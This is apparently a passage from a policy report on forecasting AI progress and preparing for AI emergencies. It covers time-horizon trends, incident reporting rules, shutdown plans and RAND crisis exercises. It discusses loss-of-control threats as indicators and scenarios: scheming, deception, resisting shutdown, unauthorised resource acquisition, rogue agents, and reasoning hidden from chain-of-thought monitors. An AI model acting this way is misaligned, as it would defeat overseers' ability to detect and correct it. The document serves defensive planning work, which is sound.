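METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It based its conclusion that Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to judge the risk from one model, but citing Sol as evidence that the trend continued would be circular. OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

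Some measurement problems are much smaller than the difference between 11 hours and 270, which many plans would depend on. In March, METR (2026) described a mistake in its statistical model. Correcting it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which is about a month of progress at an 89-day doubling time. Few plans depend on a month. The correction matters a bit more for the growth rate, because it had less effect on older models.

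People also read the numbers as more precise than they are. Writing for METR (2026), one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors complains of this and adds that a horizon is not how long an AI can work independently, since the hours refer to human labour. A model with a ten-hour horizon might finish a ten-hour task in ten minutes, or fail at a one-hour job that is messier than the test tasks.

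Ordinary benchmarks more obviously stop being useful as scores approach the maximum. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, after which many leading models clustered in the high 80s. A planner who extrapolated from that plateau would have concluded that progress had stopped. High scores can also mislead. In one experiment, GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing answer option 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen test questions during training. Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a popular ranking, so the result was a poor guide to the model users could download.

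### How often trends jump

A random walk allows for good and bad years, but it assumes that most shocks are of ordinary size. Some shocks are much larger. A *discontinuity* is a jump in a measured series worth many years of progress at its earlier rate. If a series at 600 has been rising by two units a year and reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, which is a 95-year discontinuity.

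AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, looked for such jumps in the history of technology in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), and added cases until 2020. Of the 38 trends it examined, 20 had a jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and 15 had one equal to at least 100 years. Many of these jumps are doubtful because the earlier trend was unclear, so the researchers also judged which ones clearly departed from the past. They found ten events that clearly did so by at least 100 years, affecting 12 of the 38 trends (32%).

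*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes ten discontinuities that have little in common. They include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, nuclear weapons, a German gun built to frighten Parisians, and a superconductor that works at unusually high temperatures.

AI Impacts began with inventions that looked like possible discontinuities, took suggestions from others, and then picked measures for which it could find data. It therefore calls the resulting 32% a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump, and the figure is not the chance that an arbitrary trend will jump. The 32% could also be too low, because some of the records covered only short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

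Starting from a general list of technologies avoids most of this selection. One person quickly judged 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, mainly by reading their entries, and found a big discontinuity in 12 of them (24%). If we assume that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, the rate falls to 4 in 50 (8%). These figures are rough, but they suggest that large jumps are uncommon in any one trend but not extremely rare, so an organisation that depends on a dozen trends should expect to meet one eventually.

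These rates are hard to apply to AI because the definition measures jumps in years of earlier progress, and AI's earlier progress has been very fast. At a seven-month doubling time, ten years of progress is 17 doublings, or more than a hundred-thousandfold. If time horizons rose tenfold overnight, that would be less than two years' progress and AI Impacts would not count it, though it would clearly matter to the people who had to secure the model. So the study probably overstates how often trends make enormous jumps, and it provides little evidence about smaller jumps that could invalidate an AI laboratory's annual plan.

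A large departure from a trend may also be due partly to fitting the wrong curve. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years early compared with an exponential trend in the size of British warships. But warship sizes had grown faster than exponentially, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years early compared with a curve that allows for this.

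Some jumps in a trend can be predicted by tracking a second trend. Aeroplanes gained speed and range for years without affecting the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing, because none could fly that far. When one crossed non-stop in 1919, it averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liners. Grace argues that a careful observer could likewise have predicted the jump to intercontinental missiles, since any unpowered missile that can cross an ocean has to travel extremely fast. An AI system that must get many steps right in a row could show a similar jump, because steady gains in reliability would have little effect until it could finish the whole job. A planner can look for such jumps by asking what stops a fast-improving method from competing and how quickly that obstacle is shrinking.

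### When the series holds and the outcome does not

A forecaster who tracks only one measure of a technology can miss a sudden jump in another. The first transatlantic telegraph reduced the time needed to send a short message by as much as the previous trend would have in over 2,000 years. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, though, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. When AI Impacts measured telecommunications by the amount of information carried and the distance, it found no discontinuity. Nuclear weapons released vastly more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar.

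A broad measure of AI progress can stay on trend while one ability improves faster than expected. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, first estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months. It later revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded even that trend. Over two years, an 8-month doubling time gives eightfold growth and a 4.7-month one gives about 34-fold. Meanwhile, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, stayed roughly on its trend. Because a broad index averages many abilities, a surge in one barely changes the score. Someone defending a power grid should therefore follow the cyber estimates and can mostly ignore the index.

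Another example is how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Reasoning models usually write a *chain of thought* before answering, which overseers can read for signs of bad intentions. The more a model can do without one, the less overseers have to read. A forecast using data from 2019 to April 2026 had a median prediction that the time horizon for such unwritten reasoning could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra is close to the limit of these tests too, but even the low end is above the 7 minutes predicted for 2028, more than a year ahead of the forecast.

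An outcome can also lag behind the trend used to predict it. In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial of AI coding tools with experienced programmers. According to Sarma and colleagues, the programmers were 19% slower with the tools but believed they had been 20% faster. Time horizons on programming tasks were rising steeply at the time. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the trial is weak evidence about today's models. It is still a reason for a government worried about jobs to track employment and output as well as test scores.

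Compute thresholds have this weakness too, because a company can release a better model that used less training compute. A planner can check for this problem by listing each step between the series and the harm and asking which steps have failed before. For a cyber plan, the steps might run from general scores to performance in simulated attacks to success against real defences. The plan needs fewer assumptions if the planner can measure the later steps.

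### Forecasts and pauses that change the series

Technology forecasts can change the trends they predict because the people who read them also build the technology. Forecasts of road deaths, by contrast, have little effect on the number of deaths. Sarma and colleagues use Moore's law as their example. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noticed a regular pattern in the number of transistors on a chip. The industry then adopted the pattern as a schedule, and each firm worked to keep up because it expected its rivals to. Moore said it had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy.

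This made Moore's law more reliable for as long as firms kept paying for it, but it also means that the historical trend is weak evidence of what would happen if they stopped. AI forecasts may work in the same way. A forecast of rapid progress attracts money and talent, which speed up progress, and a pessimistic one can put investors off. A forecast can also make itself wrong, for example by alarming a government into restricting development.

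Deliberate pauses, like those in training at OpenAI in 2026, affect the data more directly. Suppose a laboratory delays its next model by two months while horizons are doubling every four months. On the planned release date, the best available model is behind the trend by a factor of about 1.4. Whether later models catch up depends on why the trend was straight. If the series is a random walk, it stays two months behind permanently. But if research continued during the pause, the next model may return to the old trend, and a planner who mistook the flat stretch for a slowdown will not expect the catch-up.

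Public series usually include only models that outsiders can test. When a laboratory finishes a model but does not release it, the series stays flat even though the company may be using the model internally. Such a series is good enough for estimating what criminals can rent next month, but not for estimating the risk of an accident at the laboratory. Before changing a forecast because of a slow quarter, a planner should find out whether the developers were unable to go faster or chose not to.

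### The cost of distrusting trends

Still, a planner who discounted every steep trend in AI would often have been wrong. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which both AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress on benchmarks. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert in its surveys was substantially underestimating progress.

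Simple extrapolation was also too cautious. METR's seven-month doubling time, published in March 2025, implies 2.4-fold growth over nine months. METR reports that actual growth over the next nine months was about sixfold. Lowering the forecast to be safe would have made it less accurate.

The error formula is symmetrical in logarithms, so a three-year factor of 2.9 means that the outcome is as likely to be 2.9 times the forecast as to be the forecast divided by 2.9. Uncertainty about a trend is therefore a reason to widen the range in both directions, not to expect less progress. If being unprepared for fast progress would do more harm than preparing too early, as is probably true for a team that secures models against theft, the planner should give more attention to the upper end of the range.

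Steep trends are a good basis for forecasting test scores over the next year or two, but not for predicting when transformative AI will arrive. In Farmer and Lafond's test, progress more than 11 years ahead tended to be slightly slower than forecast. Predictions of arrival dates also have a worse record than benchmark forecasts. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when human-level AI would arrive, in which experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier ones that had already failed. In late 2025, Kokotajlo moved his own estimate from about 2027 to about 2030.

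### Ranking the signals

Sarma and colleagues give a rough ranking of the signals people use to judge how soon very capable AI will arrive. Language models drafted most of the study under human review, so the ranking is best treated as an informed starting point.

| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Compute trends | High | Compute is necessary for capability but not sufficient |
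| Capital investment | High | Markets can be irrational and can invest too much or too little |
| Movement of forecasts toward earlier dates | High | Definitions vary and the forecasters are not a representative group |
| Continued scaling laws | Medium | New designs, training methods or tests may break the pattern |
| Specific arrival dates | Low | No track record, and very sensitive to assumptions |
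| Economic forecasts | Low | Economists and others disagree, and nobody knows how fast AI will spread |

*Scaling laws* are the regular relationships that researchers have found between a model's performance and the compute and data used to train it.

The high ratings for capital, compute and the movement of forecasts look generous, because a robust signal is supposed to be consistent and independent of the others. Investors' money pays for the chips, so capital and compute are to a large extent the same signal. Forecasters look at both before giving a date, and some of their models use compute as the main input. If investors lost confidence, all three signals could weaken together. Forecasters also share social networks and incentives with laboratories, which makes the top rating for the movement of forecasts even harder to justify.

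The order is still useful for deciding where to look hardest for trouble, starting with whatever low-rated signal the plan cannot do without.

### A checklist for planners

1. Calculate the range at the date when the plan has to work, using *s*²(*t* + *t*²/*m*), and then double the variance. If the same plan makes sense at both ends, the trend is good enough.
2. Refit the trend from at least two other starting dates. If the plan changes, write down what caused the growth rate to change and why that cause will last.
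3. Find the highest value the test can measure reliably, and work out when the trend will reach it. Pay for harder tests before then.
4. Look for a fast-improving method that a single obstacle keeps out of the series, and check how quickly the obstacle is shrinking.
5. Measure as close to the harm as possible, and keep the narrow series separate from any average that includes it.
6. After a sudden slowdown, ask whether developers hit a limit, chose to pause or stopped publishing.
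7. Keep a record of past forecasts and which way they missed. If most were too low, correct the next one upward.

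## Contingency plans and rapid-response capacity

A laboratory can use a well-checked trend to decide how many evaluators to hire, but not to predict when it will have a serious accident or what kind. It can still prepare its response. A *contingency plan* sets out who does what if a stated event occurs. *Rapid-response capacity* means people, money and authority held ready to act within hours to weeks of an event. It includes the on-call team in the example of the ten posts and a minister's legal power to take a data centre offline.

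Writing a separate plan for every possible event quickly becomes impractical. Suppose an AI incident could have four causes (an accident, criminals, a foreign state or an AI system that nobody controls), start in three kinds of place, disrupt one of five services, and be mild, serious or catastrophic. There would be 4 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 180 combinations, and the real event would probably differ from all of them. But in nearly every case, somebody has to detect the problem, decide what to do, contain the damage, inform others and help people recover. If three organisations each have a role in all five tasks, a planner has only 15 roles to define.

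Older emergency systems work in a similar way. Mengesha finds that nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and cybersecurity have all developed early warning systems, advance decisions, pre-positioned resources and rapid-response teams. Planning by function has a limit because the right way to contain an incident may depend on who or what caused it. Planners therefore still need scenarios, mainly to check whether the people assigned each job could do it.

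### A plan for loss of control

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) defines *loss of control* as a situation in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It takes this definition from the International AI Safety Report and uses it to limit its framework to potential catastrophes. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), defines the term more broadly, to cover any failure of oversight over an autonomous, general-purpose AI that could lead to catastrophe. A US Senate bill from September 2025 defines it even more broadly, to include a system that operates beyond its intended scope in a harmful way.

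A company and a regulator with different definitions of loss of control could watch the same incident and disagree about whether an emergency had begun. Somani and colleagues therefore want governments and developers to agree on a definition and on criteria for detection. Another approach is to distinguish degrees of loss of control, as *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) does, so that people can agree that a mild case is under way without calling it a catastrophe.

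Detection currently depends on pre-release tests and developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. Somani and colleagues warn that a model may behave differently in tests, and that anyone can modify an openly released model with little oversight.

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for attacks. An *indicator* is a behaviour that would suggest a developing threat, and an *indication* is documented evidence of it. Their seven indicators are:

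- scheming, or secretly pursuing goals other than the intended ones
- manipulating users or operators
- deceiving people
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing a goal that worked in training but causes harm in new situations
- drifting gradually away from safe behaviour after release

They also define warning levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1, the evidence comes only from research and tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, Level 3 consistent patterns across several deployments, and Level 4 widespread incidents with measurable harm. At Level 5, the controls have failed and corrective measures don't work. The report finds that all seven indicators had already appeared in real deployments as well as experiments, which by these definitions means at least Level 2.

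The lower warning levels mostly measure how common a behaviour is. A grave incident at one laboratory might therefore be classed as isolated until the controls had failed, so an emergency plan also needs a measure of severity. Warning levels are of little use until someone has agreed to act on them.

Somani and colleagues find no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach among companies to escalating risks. They recommend that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly, and that governments protect employees who raise the alarm.

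Gruetzemacher argues that the type of incident should determine who decides. For accidents, such as many AI agents reacting to one another faster than people can follow, he recommends *circuit breakers*, which are automatic cut-offs that staff can reset quickly. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading in a crash, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. If a system is actively working against its operators, he instead recommends escalation, in which officials deliberately authorise each stronger step and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Circuit breakers face little enough political opposition to be installed now, while escalation needs authority at the level of national security.

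He divides the possible measures into three classes:

| Class | Scale of the response | After an accident | Against a system that resists control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems |
| 1 | Significant limits on critical infrastructure | Emergency orders from regulators, national controls on computing | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, an international response |
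| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of power and production as a last resort |

A Class 2 response could harm billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical care. Gruetzemacher therefore proposes that officials use a class of measures only when the incident is doing about as much damage as the measures would. This rule leaves out the chance of a false alarm. If a shutdown costs *C* and would prevent harm *H* in a real incident, it is worthwhile on average when the probability that the incident is real exceeds *C*/*H*. For a $2 billion shutdown that would prevent $20 billion in harm, the threshold is 10%. If backup systems halved the cost, the threshold would fall to 5%. This supports his case for investing in food supplies, medicines and backup power, since leaders who expect a shutdown to do less damage can order one on weaker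 evidence.

The framework's main weakness is that it leaves out detection and verification, as Gruetzemacher acknowledges. Officials can't choose between the last two columns of the table until they know whether a system is resisting control, and in the first hours they may have little evidence. Containment may also fail if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. If people can't regain control, only measures taken beforehand will help, such as fitting power stations with physical shut-off controls that nobody can override remotely.

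Even successful containment may leave the cause in place, so Gruetzemacher adds a step, threat neutralisation, before recovery. Reconnecting everything before this step would undo the containment. He suggests restarting systems in a restricted safe mode first. Recovery also has to repair the damage from the response itself, and he would judge recovery partly by whether people can still change course afterwards.

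### Whom to tell, and how soon

Laboratories, cloud companies and governments each control only part of the response, so they need to inform one another at every stage. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment, investigate the cause and require stronger security. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in the "national security case" for the system, so developers would have to report some near misses as well as actual harm.

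Existing rules are narrower. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares Chinese measures with those in Europe and the United States.

| Place | Measure | Legal status | Main emergency provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but companies can use it to show compliance with the AI Act | Report within two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches |
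| California | SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York | RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| China | Emergency response guidelines for generative AI | Guidance | Ten types of incident, four levels of severity, and procedures from prevention to recovery |

If the number of affected computers doubled every 12 hours, it would grow fourfold in 24 hours, 64-fold in 72 hours and about a thousandfold in five days. But the deadlines apply to different events, so they don't show which place would respond fastest. A short deadline also achieves little if the developer takes weeks to notice the incident.

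China has adapted its general emergency system to cover AI. Its Emergency Response Law has four phases: prevention and preparation, early warning, response, and recovery. In February 2025 the National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and the guidelines of September 2025 applied the four phases to generative AI. Chinese officials therefore have an existing structure for response and recovery, whereas the two American state laws mainly require companies to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. However, Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes.

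The paper is about emergency preparedness, but its main proposal is a form of prevention. It recommends that Chinese regulators require *frontier safety policies*, in which developers identify dangerous capabilities in advance and commit to safeguards for each one. It compares its focus to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, and acknowledges that these policies mainly help with the first two phases.

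### American preparations since 2024

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave the US federal government an early outline of what to build. They considered three scenarios: AI that escapes control after speeding up its own development, foreign theft of a powerful model, and users who get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each, they asked how the government would find out and what it could do. In the first scenario, some employees are worried about the new system but don't know whom to contact in government, or whether anyone would take them seriously.

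Their ten recommendations include regular interviews with staff at AI companies, a hotline with trained operators, and government auditors inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. They also call for an AI emergency unit, formal plans for particular scenarios, regular drills and a clearer division of responsibility among agencies. At the time, the government's National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risk.

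Some of this now exists, but much of the progress has come from the states. California's law gives developers a way to report severe incidents to the state government, and New York's will add another. The Trump administration published an AI Action Plan in 2025, which the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) called an ambitious foundation but a high-level blueprint, with open questions about implementation and legal authority. IFP, another think tank, recommends that Congress give the government's AI testing centre at least $84 million a year and the power to advise senior officials directly. It also asks the White House to set clear roles, which Wasil and colleagues had requested in 2024.

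### The same crisis, played four times

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises tested how senior officials might handle a loss of control over AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, starting in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. Participants played members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, which advises the president, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

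In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second, set a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories, and nobody knows their motives.

Identifying the attacker mattered most, because the best response depended on who it was, and a government could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. If China had launched the attack, participants considered it an act of war and wanted to deter further Chinese action near Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, participants wanted China in an international coalition. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks.

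The participants also didn't know which systems to shut down, or whether the government could shut them down. They had no list of the most vulnerable infrastructure, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They didn't know what side effects their emergency measures would have. In one run, they pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks they needed to coordinate a response. Two groups discussed what to ask of the public, and disagreed about whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves.

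The participants found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible for the crisis, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. These measures would help in many different kinds of events, and the participants wanted them in place before a crisis, along with a detailed response plan and a team that could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI system.

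An exercise like this is useful for finding gaps. If experienced officials look for a shutdown plan and can't name one, the government should find out whether it has one. But an exercise can't show how likely the crisis is, because its designers chose the scenario. This one also didn't test whether the preparations would work. Participants asked for faster attribution, but no group played the game with it, so there were no results to compare. Smith and colleagues suggest adding such capabilities in future runs and describe their results as an initial view.

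Four runs are also a small sample. Even if they were a random sample of similar groups, a problem that came up in all four could affect as few as 47% of such groups, at the usual 95% confidence level (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The groups differed, too. Current or former officials took only 17 of the 50 places, and 11 of those were in the fourth run.

### Agreements that wait for a crisis

Participants in every run wanted a way to talk to China about a rogue AI, and plans for quick international cooperation. Governments would struggle to arrange either from scratch in a week. Chatham House, a London policy institute, argues that governments in a crisis usually use existing mechanisms and seldom create new ones. It recommends that they draft agreements now and leave them dormant until a crisis makes them politically possible.

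Environmental policy offers a precedent for preparing plans in advance. The United States led the drafting of an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, to phase down chemicals called hydrofluorocarbons. The draft was ready years before countries had the political will to adopt it. Once they did, the existing text let them agree relatively quickly, and they adopted it in 2016 as the Kigali Amendment.

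The precedent shows that preparing a draft before it has political support can be useful, but the support in that case did not come from a sudden emergency. The negotiators also had a treaty to amend and a defined group of chemicals to restrict. AI has no comparable global treaty, and governments still disagree about which systems or uses to restrict.

Chatham House sets three conditions for a dormant agreement to work. Countries must settle its core first, including the main obligations, the wording and the general approach to enforcement. The rest should consist of separate parts that governments can adapt to the crisis. Countries should also be ready to enforce the agreement through existing bodies, at least at first, because building a new one takes time. They could agree on a draft without committing to adopt it, and leave the hardest questions about sovereignty and cost until later.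 This would make drafting easier, but countries would then have to argue about some of those questions during the crisis.

Governments can prepare dormant powers at home too. Chatham House suggests laws that let officials demand data from companies and impose temporary restrictions once specified conditions are met. Courts and legislatures would have to supervise these powers to prevent misuse. Chatham House also proposes rapid-response teams of experts from allied countries' AI safety institutes, which already test models together. It further proposes emergency hotlines between leaders, like the one Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis.

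### The coordination gap

Mengesha uses the term *coordination gap* for the lack of joint planning in company safety policies, which concentrate on prevention. Each company sets its own conditions for tightening safeguards and mostly considers one type of hazard at a time. A cyberattack that disables safety systems at a biological laboratory could fail to fit any one type. So could a model that copies itself out of a company's control but can't improve itself further, since nobody has agreed how serious that would be.

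Other fields have closed similar gaps in different ways. US agencies each bring together the owners and operators in one sector of critical infrastructure. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain disease outbreaks by a deadline, and nuclear regulators share a standard scale for describing accidents. These arrangements let people agree before a crisis on who talks to whom and what terms mean.

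AI companies have little incentive to build such arrangements themselves because coordinated response is a *public good*, meaning its benefits also reach people who don't pay for it. Suppose a shared response team costs $10 million a year and reduces expected losses by $3 million for each of five companies and by $20 million for everyone else combined. The total benefit is $35 million, but no company would spend $10 million to save itself $3 million. If all five agreed to pay $2 million each, any one of them would still do better by dropping out while the others kept paying. Companies also like to keep their plans vague, since a published commitment weakens their position with regulators and competitors.

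Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write a set of crisis scenarios. Laboratories, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file "if-then" plans covering what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. Because the plans would follow a standard format, the authority could compare them, find gaps and conflicts, and test them in exercises. For example, if a cloud company planned to cut off a laboratory's servers when the laboratory would need them to investigate, the two could resolve the conflict before a crisis. The authority could keep sensitive filings confidential.

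A basic version needs only scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises, and it could start in one country. It would help participants learn what the others would do, but it wouldn't fund the shared team. Mengesha's fuller version also tries to change incentives. Companies with better plans might get lighter regulation, access to public computing or a better chance at government contracts, and a company that failed to act on its plan would forfeit a bond.

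### Objections to planning for failure

Contingency plans go out of date, sometimes quickly. If a plan depends on ten people, each with a 15% chance of changing jobs in a year, the chance that all ten are still in place at the end of it is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. Updating the contact list every three months raises the chance that it is fully correct just before each update to about 67%. Descriptions of dangerous models go out of date even faster, while the broad division of responsibilities can last for years. Mengesha accepts that monitoring systems decay without steady funding, and wants the registry's scenarios to be updated based on drills and real incidents.

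Companies may also file plans that they can't carry out or don't intend to. Their record on voluntary promises gives some reason to worry. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the 20 companies that promised safety frameworks at a 2024 summit in Seoul had failed to publish one, and that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

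Bonds would help only if they were large enough. If pausing a model would cost a company $100 million, and the authority had a 50% chance of catching a failure to pause, the bond would have to exceed $200 million before keeping the promise became cheaper than breaking it. A company facing a bond that large would be tempted to file a plan that rarely required it to act. The panel would have to judge the quality of each plan, which would give companies a reason to influence the panel. Mengesha recognises these dangers, including the risk that people will treat a filed plan as sufficient preparation, but argues that it is still better to coordinate imperfectly now than to wait for perfect coordination.

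The objection that readiness could weaken the will to prevent accidents is harder to settle. Gruetzemacher promotes resilience partly because it is politically easier than slowing AI development. A critic would worry that politicians could therefore fund resilience and neglect efforts to slow development. Mengesha says prevention should remain the priority for existential risks, but neither he nor Gruetzemacher offers data on whether readiness makes developers less careful.

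Suppose a laboratory has a 10% chance each year of an ordinary incident that would cause $100 million of damage. A response team that reduces the damage by 30% lowers the expected annual loss from $10 million to $7 million. If the laboratory then takes more risks because it has the team, the benefit disappears once the chance of an incident reaches about 14.3%, an increase of over 40%. In a catastrophe that nobody could reverse, the team would save almost nothing, so even a slight loss of caution would make things worse. Regulators should therefore not accept a good response plan as a reason to relax safeguards against irreversible harm.

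### What standby costs in a quiet year

Most of the cost of rapid response is staff. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five after allowing for holidays, illness and training. The laboratory that filled all ten of its posts with an on-call team would have two people on duty at any moment. If each employee costs $300,000 a year, the team costs $3 million whether or not there is an emergency, and the laboratory can't use those posts to hire ten evaluators.

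Some preparations take far fewer resources. The four runs of RAND's exercise took only about 100 hours of participants' time in total, not counting the organisers' work. A dormant agreement needs negotiators at first and occasional revision afterwards. The $84 million that IFP proposes for the federal testing centre would fund the centre's ordinary work as well as its standby capacity.

Many parts of a response system are also useful in years without an AI emergency. People who can quickly work out what an unfamiliar model is doing can test new models before release. Backup systems for power, food and health care help after storms and ordinary cyberattacks, and regular contact between companies and governments helps them deal with everyday security flaws. Some parts have almost no everyday use, such as a plan to shut down a national power grid or a bond against a broken promise.

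These everyday uses can determine whether a standby team is worth having. If the $3 million team only responded to incidents and saved $20 million in each, the laboratory would need to expect an incident in more than 15% of years to justify the cost. If the team also did $2 million worth of testing a year, the threshold would fall to 5%, and managers who disagree about the risk would be more likely to agree on hiring it.

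## Spending now or keeping options open

An organisation can leave some money or posts uncommitted and decide how to use them later, instead of paying for a standby team every year. The laboratory with ten posts could fill eight now and keep two open until it learns from next year's incidents what it needs. But with two posts empty, fewer people are testing and responding to alarms, so the laboratory gives up a fifth of its extra work while it waits.

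### What makes waiting valuable

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) worked out the value of keeping a choice about land open when the environmental costs of a project are uncertain. Henry published a similar analysis the same year. A government that preserves an old forest this year can still clear it next year, but it can't undo the clearing. Officials who compare only the average benefits of clearing and preserving undervalue preserving, because it also lets them find out what the forest is worth before they choose.

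*Option value* is the extra value of a choice that leaves later choices open, given what may be learned meanwhile. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes it as a difference between two averages. Let θ be whatever the planner will learn, and let *C*(θ) and *K*(θ) be the later benefits of clearing the forest and keeping it. Then

option value = E[max{*C*(θ), *K*(θ)}] − max{E[*C*(θ)], E[*K*(θ)]}

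where E means the average over everything the planner might learn. A planner who chooses after learning θ gets the better outcome each time, while one who chooses beforehand gets only the better average. The difference is never negative, because a planner who learns something useless can still make the choice that looked best before.

Dixit and Pindyck reached a similar result in 1994 by comparing a business investment to a financial option, which is the right, but not the duty, to buy a share at a set price. A firm that builds a factory gives up the right to decide later, and should count that loss as part of the factory's cost. Fisher shows that the two approaches are formally equivalent. Traeger (2014) explains in *On option values in environmental and resource economics* that Arrow and Fisher's measure is the value of learning to someone who has already decided to preserve, while Dixit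 and Pindyck's is the net value of preserving when learning is possible. A funder needs the net value because waiting usually has drawbacks.

Waiting has option value only if the choice is hard to reverse, more information is coming, and the planner can still act when it arrives. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, says that delay has no benefit if more information can't resolve the planner's ignorance. The chapter also warns that waiting can itself do permanent damage. A government that postpones climate policy avoids spending money it can't recover, but the planet keeps warming in the meantime. AI safety resembles the climate case, because nobody can go back and do the research that a dangerous system needed before its release.

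Option value can also matter less than ordinary estimates of costs and benefits. The OECD describes one of the few attempts to measure option value, a study of Costa Rican forests. Bulte and colleagues (2002) found that uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but that this mattered considerably less than valuing the forest properly.

### Two plans and a year's wait

In this hypothetical example, a funder thinks transformative AI is equally likely to arrive early or late, and can pay for either plan S, which suits short timelines, or plan L, which suits long ones.

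| | AI arrives early | AI arrives late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan S | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Plan L | 30 | 100 | 65 |

If the funder has to commit now, it should choose plan L and expect 65. Suppose that it could instead wait a year, at a cost of 15% of whatever the plan would have paid. Let *r* be the chance that the year settles the question. If it does, the funder picks the right plan and gets 100 before the cost of delay. If it doesn't, the funder falls back on plan L and its average of 65. Waiting is therefore worth

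0.85 × (100*r* + 65(1 − *r*)) = 0.85 × (65 + 35*r*)

which exceeds 65 only if *r* is more than about 33%. If the year was certain to settle the question, waiting would be worth 85. But if the delay cost 40% of the payoff, even perfect information would bring only 60, so the funder should never wait. The break-even cost with perfect information is 35%.

Time alone won't usually bring *r* up to a third. If a funder spreads a 20% chance of arrival evenly over five years, an uneventful first year raises the chance of arrival in the remaining four only from 16% to about 17%. To justify waiting, the funder needs a reason to expect better evidence, such as a test that could show whether a new training method works.

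Waiting is most attractive when the plans look about equally good. In *Irreversible Investment in Alternative Projects*, Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve (2003) prove a version of this for an investor choosing between a small project and a large one, such as a gas and a nuclear power station. The investor should wait when the price of electricity is near the level at which the two are equally profitable, even at some prices where either project would be worth starting immediately if it were the only one available. In the example, if the chance of early arrival were 90% instead of 50%, starting plan S would be better than waiting, because plan S would be worth 92 on average and waiting could never bring more than 85.

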